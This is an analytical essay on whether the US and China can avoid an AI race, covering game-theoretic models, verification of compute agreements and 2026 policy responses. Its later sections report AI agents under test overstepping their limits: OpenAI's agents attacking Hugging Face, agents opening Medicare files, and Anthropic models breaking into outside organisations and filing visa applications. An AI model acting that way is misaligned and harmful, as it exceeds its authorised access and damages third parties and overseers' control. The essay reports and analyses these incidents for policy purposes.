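Rendall and colleagues recommend joint American and Chinese research on AI safety, which many people regard as uncontroversial, partly because it might succeed even if agreements to limit AI fail. Whichever country deployed superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it. One objection is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when safety improves. This objection is weak at present because both countries are already developing AI quickly and have no mutual restraint to lose. It would become stronger if they ever agreed to hold back, because each safety advance would make it more tempting to resume rapid development.

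*The IAEA Solution*, a paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. Both sides keep the pact because they gain from it. But when the rewards of being first are high, whether rivals can avoid a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

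### Whether there is a finish line

All these models assume that somebody can win. Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, two law professors, dispute this in their Lawfare essay *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026). Military competition over AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing that ended the space race, because each side keeps accumulating capabilities. A leader could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson think policymakers who want such a victory should say so openly.

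Nuclear history partly supports them. As Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out, America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The United States did not use it to stop the Soviet programme.

Like ChinaTalk, Arbel and Tokson argue that an AI lead erodes as the leader's advances spread to rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning at length before giving them. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own. Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they used to train their own. If a leader's progress speeds up its rival in this way, developing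 AI faster does not widen the gap by much.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last. For decades, few countries have been able to match American stealth aircraft or the machines that print the most advanced chips, because making them depends on factories, capital and know-how that nobody can copy from a paper. Because AI runs on those chips, the Americans' lead in computing power may last longer than their lead in ideas.

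People who believe in the race can reply, as Hendrycks and Khoja do, that a lead of a few months could become permanent once AI systems improve themselves. Arbel and Tokson answer that technological progress usually brings diminishing returns, and that a self-improving system would still need chips and electricity. In that case, a rival could catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. No developer has yet fully automated AI research, so neither side has direct evidence. The disagreement is roughly the difference between a prize of 7 and a prize of 20 or more, which is large enough to change the game.

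A government could be right to want a lead even if the prize is modest. Arbel and Tokson say an American lead is worth having, but they object to treating it as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to medicines, cars and power stations.

### Whether China is racing

A race also requires both countries to be trying to win. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither country imposing the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington does not seem to be racing consistently either, since it is willing to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that the two countries are not converging on the same path to AI leadership.

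If China isn't racing, Americans may have got the idea that it is from people with a commercial interest in saying so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the industry has used the idea to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks of New America, a research institute, told the publication, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The idea could still be true even though it is useful to lobbyists, and the article accepts that some of those who argue for it have legitimate concerns.

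Some evidence suggests that China is racing. Roussel and colleagues recount that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to develop superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Alibaba's plan is not government policy, but American companies had similar ambitions before their government adopted the language of a race. China's efforts to make every part of the AI supply chain at home are also consistent with racing, though a country would want the same thing simply to protect itself from American sanctions.

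A mistaken belief about a rival can be enough to start a race. The United States began work on the atomic bomb largely because it feared a German one. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of an AI race can cause one in a similar way. China sees American investment as a threat and invests more, which the United States then takes as proof that it was right to hurry. In the two-state example, a state that prefers to hold back will race once it is less than 67 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too, even if the rival never intended to race.

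### The Manhattan trap

Some critics accept that the winner would gain a real advantage, but argue that this makes a race self-defeating. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two premises on which the case for such a programme depends. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states understand this and put their own survival first.

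If both premises hold, they argue, a racing state would have to get past a series of dangers before it could enjoy its victory.

The first risk is war, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected an American project to undermine its deterrent might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. The United States could avoid such an attack only if its rivals did not understand what was happening, did not know about the project because it was kept secret, or expected to win themselves. Rivals who did not understand would not be racing, so the United States would not need to race them. Secrecy is unlikely to work for a project that requires huge data centres. And if China thought it could win, the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

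If the project survived, its builders might lose control of the result, and an uncontrolled system that could defeat every army would threaten the country that built it. AI would have to improve very suddenly to give one country a decisive advantage, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Sudden improvement would also leave safety researchers the least time to adapt their methods.

Finally, a superintelligence that remained under control would give whoever commanded it overwhelming power at home. A small group in a company or a security agency could use it to overthrow the government, so the project could destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend.

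Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it believed the other would. Because the dangers of racing are so large, neither needs to be very sure that the other will hold back. In their illustrative table, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. With those values, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same.

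That low figure depends on their numbers, especially on the assumption that racing alone is far worse than joint restraint. In the two-state example it was only somewhat worse, and a state needed to be 67 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. The requirement can rise much further under their own premise that a state would regard falling under a rival's power as a worst-case outcome, on a par with human extinction. If losing counts as a harm of 50 in the two-state example, the same as an accident, a state should hold back only if it is about 93 per cent sure that its rival will too.

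Another example in the paper shows the difficulty. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. A state that cares above all about survival would go ahead, even at a 10 per cent risk of human extinction. It would hold back only if it could reduce the risk of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent, for example by checking what China was doing.

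Rendall and colleagues agree that a race is dangerous but doubt that war is so likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to go to war over what looks like harmless computing. But they note that states have sometimes risked nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining an advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders who don't believe in superintelligence are less likely to start a preventive war, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

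The argument also applies only to governments that accept its premises. A government may want to lead in AI for exports, better weapons or influence over technical standards, without expecting it to overturn the nuclear balance. And a government that expects a decisive weapon but thinks it will be easy to control will see only the risks in the left-hand column of the table. Trump has spoken of AI roughly this way, as a prize for whoever wins and not as something that could escape. Katzke and Futerman show that a well-informed government hoping for such a weapon ought to be afraid, but they can't show that any particular government is well informed.

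### How far ahead the United States is

Even a government that sees the danger may think it can be careful only if it has a comfortable lead. Estimates of the American lead over China differ widely. Asia Society puts the gap between the two countries' best models at roughly two to three months in 2026, down from earlier estimates of 12 to 14 months. ChinaTalk estimated six or seven months during the debate over Amodei's proposal.

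A single figure can't fully show how close the race is. According to Asia Society, two Chinese video-generation models significantly outperform their rivals from OpenAI and Google. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese, but this was largely because of their low cost and is weak evidence of who leads in capability. Comparisons of released models also leave out those that developers are still using only internally, which matter most if the danger comes from AI speeding up AI research.

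Asia Society takes the shrinking gap as a sign that chip controls don't preserve a lead, since the gap shrank while Washington was tightening the controls. But nobody knows how fast it would have shrunk without them.

The table shows how much of its lead the United States would use up by delaying on its own. The middle column assumes China gains a month for every month of delay. The last column assumes it gains only half a month, because the delay would also limit what Chinese developers learn from American releases. ChinaTalk expects an effect of this kind, but the one-half figure is only illustrative.

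| American delay | Lead used up at a month per month | Lead used up at half a month per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 0.5 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |

The 30-day testing window in Trump's June order is shorter than either estimate of the lead. Three months of testing could use up all of a two-to-three-month lead. Six months would use it up even at the slower rate, but would leave part of a seven-month lead. The extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research is too long for either lead, although a single year might just fit within the longer one at the slower rate. Each of these is a one-off delay. If the United States added three months to each model while China added nothing, the United States would have to regain the lost time before the next model.

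It isn't clear that a longer lead would make the race safer. It would in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because a leader who is further ahead takes more precautions. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard may be the greater danger. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners on safety to try to take the lead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, it avoids using a risky technology unless it draws level.

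The formulas of Roussel and colleagues point to the same problem. If a catastrophe is three times as bad as a win is good, two equal states are in a trust dilemma and may both pause. But if one of them instead has a lead slightly larger than the boost a state gets from racing, the leader does best to pause whatever its rival does, as Amodei would hope. The laggard does best to race, because this raises its chance of winning from about 12 per cent to 38. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. A lead of that size would make the United States careful but give China a reason to race.

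## Whether rivals can detect cheating in time

A state may be willing to hold back if its rival does, but it still has to know whether the rival is holding back. No authority stands above the two states, so the only penalty for cheating is the other side's response when it finds out. The cheater keeps whatever it gained before then, so the threat of a response deters cheating only if discovery is likely to come soon.

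### How long a breach can stay hidden

In the example of two states and a prize, each state chose only once. Suppose they choose again every quarter. Each gets *R* per quarter while both hold back and *P* while both race. A state that races in secret while its rival holds back gets *T* per quarter, which is more than *R*. The rival notices after *k* quarters, and from then on both race. Each state values a payoff next quarter at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

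Holding back for ever is worth *R*/(1 − δ). Cheating brings *T* for *k* quarters and *P* in every later quarter, which is worth [*T*(1 − δᵏ) + *P*δᵏ]/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

δᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. The table uses these illustrative figures and a δ of 0.9.

| Quarters the breach stays hidden | δᵏ | Value of cheating | Value of restraint |
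|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 14.0 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 23.8 | 30 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 28.7 | 30 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 30.9 | 30 |

Restraint holds if cheating stays hidden for up to six quarters, but fails at seven. If the discount factor δ were 0.8, perhaps because a government faced an election, restraint would fail at four quarters. With δ at its original value, it would fail at three if the payoff from secret racing were 9 instead of 5.

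MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* lists the general requirements for this kind of cooperation: patience, enough information about what others have done, and punishments that players would really carry out. The threat of punishment is credible here because a state that finds its rival racing does better to race too. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends to delayed information the standard result that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation. But delay makes cooperation harder. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) describes earlier research in which players in a prisoner's dilemma could change their choice at any moment and cooperated more when they could retaliate faster.

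### When one hidden success ends the game

The formula assumes that the rival always has another quarter in which to punish the cheater. But if four quarters of secret work bring a permanent victory worth 5 a quarter, and the rival would need six quarters to notice, cheating is worth 50 and restraint 30. More patience doesn't help, because 5 a quarter for ever is better than 3 a quarter for ever at any value of δ.

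*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the same problem in a game with a known last round. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both players expect it there. The threat of punishment then fails in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

Real monitoring detects cheating by chance more than on a fixed schedule. In the ordinary game, an 11 per cent chance of discovery each quarter would deter a cheater. The chance would have to be about 22 per cent if four undetected quarters brought victory worth 5 a quarter for ever, and about 44 per cent if victory were worth 20 a quarter.

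How good monitoring must be therefore depends on whether one side can win the race permanently. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting parity and its own vulnerability, and that a race for a lasting monopoly may lack that basis for restraint.

A cheater can also gain a lasting advantage without winning outright. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that agree to develop at a fraction *g* of full speed. A company that secretly runs at full speed for a time *L* gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which it keeps after its rivals find out. If the agreed pace is half speed, a breach that stays hidden for six months produces a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Companies can shorten the time a breach stays hidden by disclosing their models' capabilities before release.

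The time available to detect cheating may also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that two countries can sustain restraint only while catching up in secret would take a follower long enough for the other side to discover the breach and put its response into effect. As that time shrinks, the countries need more intensive monitoring, until it costs more than they are willing to pay. Cheaper monitoring or a larger gain from cooperating could offset this.

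Arms control officials have long judged verification by whether it leaves time to respond. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, said in December 1987 that the United States had to detect any militarily significant breach "in time for us to respond". A copy of his speech accompanies the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He was defending a treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and he admitted that the Soviets might hide a few. But they couldn't test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing, so the hidden missiles would not form a usable force. Outsiders have fewer chances to notice a hidden AI model, because its developer can test and use it inside the building where it was trained.

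### What each method can show

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking that a state's declared computing follows the rules and checking that the state has no large undeclared computing operations. A cheater will exploit whichever check is weaker. Six largely independent layers of verification could each cover both tasks: features built into chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

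The table covers these methods and some simpler ones. The timings are rough inferences from how each method works.

| Method | What it detects | How soon | Does it exist today? | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Chips going to undeclared sites | Before anyone uses them | Partly, with gaps for chips already sold | Who owns chips, and where |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | Often during construction | Yes | Little beyond the site itself |
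| Power records | Large, steady electricity use | Once the site is running | Yes, if utilities cooperate | Customers' electricity use |
| On-site inspections | Undeclared chips, tampering | At the next visit | Yes | Layout and equipment, and more with deeper access |
| Traffic and power sensors | Computing that doesn't match declarations | Continuously, once installed | Not yet at the necessary scale | Models and data, unless the device is secure |
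| On-chip records | Which code and data produced a model | Whenever the chip reports | Early versions, probably hackable | The same, unless encryption holds |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Breaches that many people know about | Unpredictable | Yes | Whatever else staff reveal |

New chips are easiest to count because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one company makes the most advanced lithography machines and three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If states could not track production, they could even halt it. Export controls give governments a reason to build some of the verification tools now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes video inspections of data centres and audits of how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer. It suggests using these measures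 to test methods for later agreements.

On-site inspection has the longest record. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines it with accounts of nuclear material, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares each of the agency's tools with options for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as deployable now, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. A developer might also erase a forbidden model before inspectors arrive.

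*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an early survey of the field, found that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but argued that states could often compensate by giving inspectors more access. The technical methods have not matured, so states still face roughly the same trade-off between relying on them and granting more access. Chips can already sign records of what they run, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic that rely on related features. But Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million insecure chips would cost $120 billion.

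Separate devices avoid some of these problems, since both sides can examine them and fit them to existing chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that states could design and install such devices after perhaps several months of focused work, whereas new on-chip features would take years to spread. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one version, which records traffic between a data centre and the outside world but does not help find undeclared data centres.

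People can reveal breaches at both declared and hidden sites. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues expect groups this large to find it hard to keep a secret. They suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, so that a government can't easily silence a whistleblower. A government could still confine the work to a small, closely watched team, and as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people need to know about it.

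Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then, which is a problem for the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen.

A shared testing standard for public releases would be easier to check than a limit on training. A rival would know about a new model on the day it came out, and could then ask when the tests began and whether they were genuine. But a developer could still use an untested model in secret. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concentrated on unauthorised development and left detecting unauthorised use to future work.

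### Small sites, old chips and better algorithms

Sceptics doubt that inspectors could find hidden computing at all. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100 chips or the equivalent, which draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Power records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because a site with 100 chips uses about as much electricity as a mid-size business, of which there are millions. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, even 100,000 chips might escape notice, though hiding that many would be difficult.

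The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has located only about 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that roughly a million will still have no known owner after further work.

Whether this matters depends on the limit the states have agreed. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals to ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the table assumes that a developer achieves 40 per cent of that.

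| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

Under the lowest limit, the one in MIRI's draft, a cheater could finish a forbidden run in a month at a site that satellites would probably miss. Under the highest limit, the run would take most of a year and need a site large enough to be hard to hide.

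Better algorithms gradually remove that advantage. After three years of progress at the rate MIRI's draft assumes, 10,000 hidden chips could match today's 10²⁷-operation training run in three and a half months instead of eight years. Developers are also learning to spread training over many small sites. If they could train on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, monitoring AI chips would not detect it.

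Supporters of verification accept much of this. Baker and colleagues don't expect states to prevent a given capability for ever. They want agreements to cover the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same capabilities become cheap. Harack and colleagues designed their proposals assuming that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can train across small data centres. Spreading out the training also tends to involve more people, any of whom might reveal it.

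Koopmanschap and Barten add that if states track all new chips, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. The hidden stock could not grow after that, and it would age. This supports MIRI's case for an early start, but it does not help with chips that a state hid before signing.

### The secrets that inspection reveals

A state may refuse inspections even if it intends to comply. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state being watched. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that better technology doesn't always help, because a tool that reveals more about compliance may also reveal more that a rival could use in war. The danger is acute in AI because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have much of what the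 developer spent years building.

Harack and colleagues propose a way to check a model without the developer handing it over. While the developer trains the model, approved hardware produces short codes that are tied to the exact data and program but don't reveal them. Later, the developer brings the data and program to a neutral data centre that both states built and guard. The codes prove that nothing has changed, the centre's computers run the agreed tests, and only the results leave the building. States would still have to make such a centre secure against the world's best hackers.

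Both governments would also have to decide how much certainty is enough, and their wish to win can affect that decision. According to the preface to Krass's 1985 book on verification for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable. Officials who want to keep racing can always ask for another safeguard against cheating, while those who want a deal can play down the risk of hidden chips.

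## Whether accidents and public pressure change a government's priorities

A government's desire to win the AI race can weaken. Governments have usually separated safety regulation from industry promotion only after a disaster, and the plan to use a lead in AI to work on safety depends on officials noticing that the danger has grown. The second half of 2026 is a partial test of whether accidents and public pressure change priorities, because several AI accidents and a US national election came within five months of each other.

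In the worked example on testing, an accident matters if it changes what officials believe. At *c* = 2 the government did no testing. Suppose an accident persuades it that every risk is twice as high as it thought. The risk is then 20 per cent without testing, 10 per cent after three months of testing and 5 per cent after six. The expected total harm is 20, 16 or 17 units, so the government tests for three months. But if an AI system breaks into a company, officials also learn that it would make a good weapon. If the accident therefore doubles *c* to 4 as well, the totals are 20, 22 and 29, and the government again does no testing.

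### What governments learned from July to September

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, later found that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The government would have learned nothing in the first week from a rule requiring developers to report incidents, because OpenAI did not yet know it had one to report.

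AI agents also opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents also sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications during tests between May and August. In September, the heads of several leading developers asked for a slower pace.

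Nobody is known to have died in these incidents, so they were less shocking than an air crash or a reactor accident. But they are directly relevant to loss of control, because the agents did things their developers had not intended. The attack on Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so a safeguard that applies only at release would not have prevented it.

### Washington before the election

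Trump at first dismissed the developers' warnings. He rejected calls for safety rules three times in three days, by Scribner's count in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026) reports that he also claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI. In a telephone call to Jensen Huang, quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he called the whole thing a hoax and said that people who attack AI were playing into the hands of those who don't want it to happen, possibly including China.

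On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The inquiry could give the government information that developers have not volunteered. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, the disclosure did not cause the inquiry.

The day before, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but they are voluntary, and breaking them carries no legal penalty. An auditor may help a company understand its own risks, but it improves the government's process model only if the government sees the findings.

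On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report, so its recommendations are not due before February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter proposes examining whether the law should require developers to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards. Such a requirement would restore some of the information the government lost when Trump repealed Biden's reporting rules.

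Clayton has been firmer than the president. He told an interviewer on 17 October that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website. He added that the government should stay informed without "holding people back". After the force's first meeting, he listed China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors and said, "We need to stay ahead of them," according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

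The force therefore has the same two goals as the government that created it. Its report must cover both the risks of AI and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Its members include Pete Hegseth, who ranked speed above avoiding "imperfect alignment". A presidential science council led by David Sacks will study the risks for the force. The council plans to consult outside experts, including Nobel laureates, but in May Sacks warned Trump against even voluntary testing. If the study underestimates the danger, the force may recommend too little even if its members want to prevent accidents.

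Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, objected that the force had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress. This president or a later one could dissolve it as easily as Trump created it.

### What voters said about AI

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their majorities as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

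Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. However, the poll combines AI with data centres and doesn't show which party voters favoured because of them. Voters could also regard other issues as crucial.

CBS News interviewed thousands of voters at polling places on election day and in the weeks before. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most thought AI does more harm than good, and that large majorities opposed a data centre in their own community. But AI data centres were not the most important issue, and most Republicans who opposed them voted Republican anyway. A separate CBS News account of why the Democrats won (2026) cites the cost of living, tariffs, immigration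 enforcement and the war with Iran, and does not mention AI.

The best evidence that AI moved votes comes from an August survey of 1,000 American adults, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. In the survey, 65 per cent opposed building data centres in their communities. Of those opponents, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 per cent for the Republican. The link between opposing data centres and planning to vote Democratic remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey measured intentions more than two months before the vote, and people annoyed with the government for another reason might have turned against both data centres and Republicans. The researchers claim only that Republican ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to the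 result, which is as much as the evidence supports.

When the researchers asked opponents to explain their opposition, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, and some of them may not have been thinking of systems that escape human control.

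Voters imposed binding limits on data centres by approving 40 of 41 ballot measures, from a 180-day moratorium in Maine to an outright ban on construction in Ohio. These may slow AI developers by making it harder to add computing power, but they don't require anyone to test a model. Developers can also build elsewhere, although Trump threatened after the election to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad.

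Congress responded to public pressure within a week, but that pressure was mostly about electricity. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, direct the federal energy regulator to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres.

### "I don't mind guardrails"

Trump softened his position five days after the election. CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. He called the risks manageable and said "I don't mind guardrails", but added that he didn't want rules that put the country in "a deep second position" (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He also said he would work with Democrats on safeguards.

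The president justified the condition by claiming that "China has no guardrails", but China does have binding rules on generative AI. Those rules have gaps, especially during training, but a president who thinks they don't exist will overestimate how much ground the United States would lose by adopting safeguards. Correcting his mistaken view of how China regulates AI could lower *c* without any agreement between the two countries.

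It is hard to tell how far he had moved. Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation" at the APEC meeting on 19 November, which would contradict the interview. Other reports, including one by the Hungarian news site Infostart, have "globalist" instead of "robust". If they are right, he was mainly rejecting international rules and could still accept American ones. But in the same sentence he also opposed anything that would "control or stifle" AI, and an effective guardrail would have to control it to some degree.

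### Congress up to December

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their largest systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

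The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults). But OpenAI's agents were running an unreleased model in a test. The exemption makes sense for tests that stay contained, since a developer shouldn't have to report every fault it finds in testing. It would need an exception for tests that reach someone else's computers.

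Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would let the federal government block unsafe models and give developers a legal duty of care, but would override state AI laws. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

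The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's work on a model, including its development and internal use, if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". No current American safety law gives the government this power during training. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties in several areas. After the election, Trahan began rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws, and added audit and disclosure requirements for when AI systems help build new ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December.

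Whether a stronger bill becomes law depends partly on the number of votes. The Democrats can pass one through the House without Republicans, but a president can veto it. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with members from both parties, might help find them. Its members want to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

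None of these bills had become law by early December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes politicians, companies and campaigners still arguing over whether a national law should replace state laws.

Restrictions on China had better prospects. The House leaders of both parties supported adding chip controls to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The immediate cause was the scandal that had led Huang to resign from Nvidia, not an AI accident. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, 11 days after he resigned, because Trump had pressured its board. His reinstatement increased support in Congress for the controls.

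### China, Europe, Britain and Australia

There is some evidence that Chinese policy is moving towards safety. In September the government released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which explicitly includes loss of control. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that officials have since announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. Such a law could reach training, which the present rules mostly leave alone, but it is only a plan for now, and the framework is guidance. Earlier versions of the framework came out in September 2024 and September 2025, so the new one was probably due regardless of that summer's events.

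Chinese developers have changed more visibly. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that only about 31 (3.6 per cent) came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes independent tests of extreme risks. DeepSeek has paid an outside body to assess whether one of its models could escape human control, and Moonshot has reduced the hacking ability of one of its models. She does not suggest that a law required any of this.

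Thorbecke expects the trend to continue partly because the Communist Party has little reason to tolerate machines that might threaten its power. That motive doesn't depend on what the United States does, so it could persist during a race. But a party worried about its power may care more about a model's answers to Chinese citizens than about whether the model attacks a foreign company, and China's existing tests already give more weight to those answers.

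The European Union's binding powers over frontier developers took effect on 2 August, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Act of 2024 had set the timetable, so the powers were not a response to the accidents, but they let the EU respond without first passing a law. Britain still had no such law. The British government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on frontier developers, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI bill and a single regulator.

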